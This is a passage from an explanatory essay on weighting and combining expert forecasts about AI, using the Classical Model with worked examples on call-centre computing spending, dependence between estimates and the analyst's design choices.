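Equal weights avoid all of these choices and are the sensible default when an analyst has no relevant seeds. On the chip-price question, they give a range of 21 to 69. If the hardware analyst's narrow range is as reliable as her record suggests, the combined range is nearly five times as wide as it needs to be. It would probably contain the answer, but it might be too wide to help someone decide whether to build a data centre.

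Cooke and Goossens name two drawbacks. A single expert who strongly disagrees with the others can greatly affect the result, and the combined range can become very wide as more experts join. Both are likely on a mixed AI panel, because experts from different fields disagree more and an analyst has to recruit several from each field.

In some of his simulations, Calleo weighted eight experts by accuracy times information but left out the usual cut-off, so every expert kept some weight. On new questions, the errors of these combinations were 13% to 19% smaller than those of equal weights. With the cut-off, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and the combinations were hardly better than equal weights. His dependence correction did not improve the forecasts and in some cases made them slightly worse. He concludes that a valid measure of calibration is not necessarily the best rule for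 weighting experts.

The result suggests that the cut-off causes some of what analysts dislike about performance weights, although the experts were simulated and the new questions were of the same kind as the seeds. But in the benchmark-heavy example, leaving out the cut-off would make no practical difference, because the evaluator's score is so far above the others.

### Splitting a target into parts

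None of the schemes so far can properly handle a target that needs all three specialties. One example is how much companies will spend in 2030 on computing for AI that answers customers' telephone calls. Assume that there will be ten billion such calls. The spending is then

calls × share AI can handle × share of those that firms give to AI × computing cost per call

The first share is close to the evaluator's field, the second to the economist's and the cost to the hardware analyst's. All three experts answer every part, with these medians:

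| Part | Evaluator | Hardware analyst | Economist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of calls AI can handle | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Share of those that firms give to AI | 75% | 60% | 30% |
| Computing cost per call | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.20 |
| Implied total | $225 million | $480 million | $240 million |

The analyst now weights the experts separately on each part, using the seed set for that subject. Each specialist gets 99% of the weight in their own field, so the combined medians are very nearly 60%, 30% and $0.10, which multiply to $180 million. Each of the three experts would have given a total of at least $225 million, so no set of weights on the whole question could have produced this answer.

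That might be a strength of the method, since each expert's total includes two guesses from outside their field. It could also mean that the parts rest on inconsistent assumptions. The economist may have said 30% because she was thinking of an AI that can handle only 40% of calls. The analyst should show the panel the combined result and ask whether anyone would change an answer after seeing the others' reasons.

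Combining the ranges takes more care. Suppose the specialists' 90% ranges are 45% to 80% for the share AI can handle, 15% to 60% for the share firms give to AI, and $0.05 to $0.20 for the cost. Multiplying the three low ends gives $34 million, and multiplying the three high ends gives $960 million. This range is much too wide, because the three quantities would rarely all be so low or so high at once.

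Cooke and Goossens describe how to combine the parts by simulation. A computer draws one value for each part from its combined distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. If the three parts are independent and their logarithms are roughly normally distributed, the 90% range for spending is about $65 million to $500 million.

But the parts are probably not independent. If computing is expensive, firms will give fewer calls to AI. Cooke and Goossens found that experts could answer a simple question about dependence. The analyst would ask the economist how likely it is that the share of calls firms give to AI is above its median, supposing the cost per call is above its own median. An answer of 50% means no dependence. If she says one in three, the correlation between the logarithms is about −0.5, and the range for spending narrows to $85 million to $380 million.

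Some estimates depend on whether a particular event happens, such as the passage of a law requiring companies to offer a human operator. In such cases, Cooke and Goossens recommend asking for the probability of each condition and a separate estimate under each. If the economist gives the law a 20% chance and expects firms to give AI 5% of calls if it passes and 30% if it doesn't, the expected share is 25%.

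It is unclear who should answer these linking questions, or how to weight the answers. How firms respond to the price of computing is partly a hardware question and partly an economic one, and none of the three seed sets tests it. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who did better on ordinary ranges tended to be worse at judging dependence. If this holds more widely, the experts who score best on the separate questions could be the wrong people to answer the linking ones.

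Splitting also depends on how good the formula is. Here the formula is nearly true by definition, provided everyone agrees on what it means for AI to handle a call. A question such as how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe has no comparable formula, and experts may disagree more about how to divide it than about any of the parts. In that case, the analyst might learn more by asking for a single answer and using equal weights.

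### The analyst's own choices

Every remedy requires the analyst to make choices that can decide the result. Someone who wants the evaluator to dominate could add a few benchmark questions and describe them as good coverage of a fast-moving field. With separate sets, the analyst must decide whether the price of using a model is a hardware question or an adoption question. With partial pooling, the analyst must choose the fraction, and with a split target, the formula.

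Excalibur, a standard program for the Classical Model, also lets the analyst choose a setting called calibration power, which scores experts as if they had answered fewer seeds. In the forty-seed example, setting it to 25% reduces the evaluator's share from 99.99% to 81% without changing any answers. Hanea and Nane advise using it only to compare studies with different numbers of seeds. Calleo notes that his simplest correction does the same thing but estimates the setting from the data instead of leaving it to the analyst. The estimate still depends on which attributes the analyst records, so he recommends publishing results under several choices.

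These settings also matter in real studies. Calleo rescored 45 published studies with assumed design effects. A design effect of 1.25 moved more than 5% of the weight in 29% of them, and a design effect of 2 did so in 44%. Even with a design effect of 2, the expert with the most weight changed in only 9% of the studies.

Cooke and Goossens want everyone with a stake in a study to commit in advance to how the analyst will choose experts and combine their views. For a mixed AI panel, that commitment should cover the seed mix, the boundaries between subjects and any correction for related seeds. The analyst could write down the target questions first, then have someone who doesn't know the panel write the seeds. Hanea and Nane suggest consulting one or two specialists who will not serve on the panel, and publishing all the questions with their types.

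An advance commitment can still lock in a bad design, so the analyst should also check how much the result depends on the seeds. Cooke and Goossens say analysts should always test the effect of removing individual seeds. In the forty-seed example, this test would be falsely reassuring, because the evaluator keeps more than 99.9% of the weight whichever seed the analyst removes. Removing all twenty benchmark seeds at once reduces his share to less than 0.001%.
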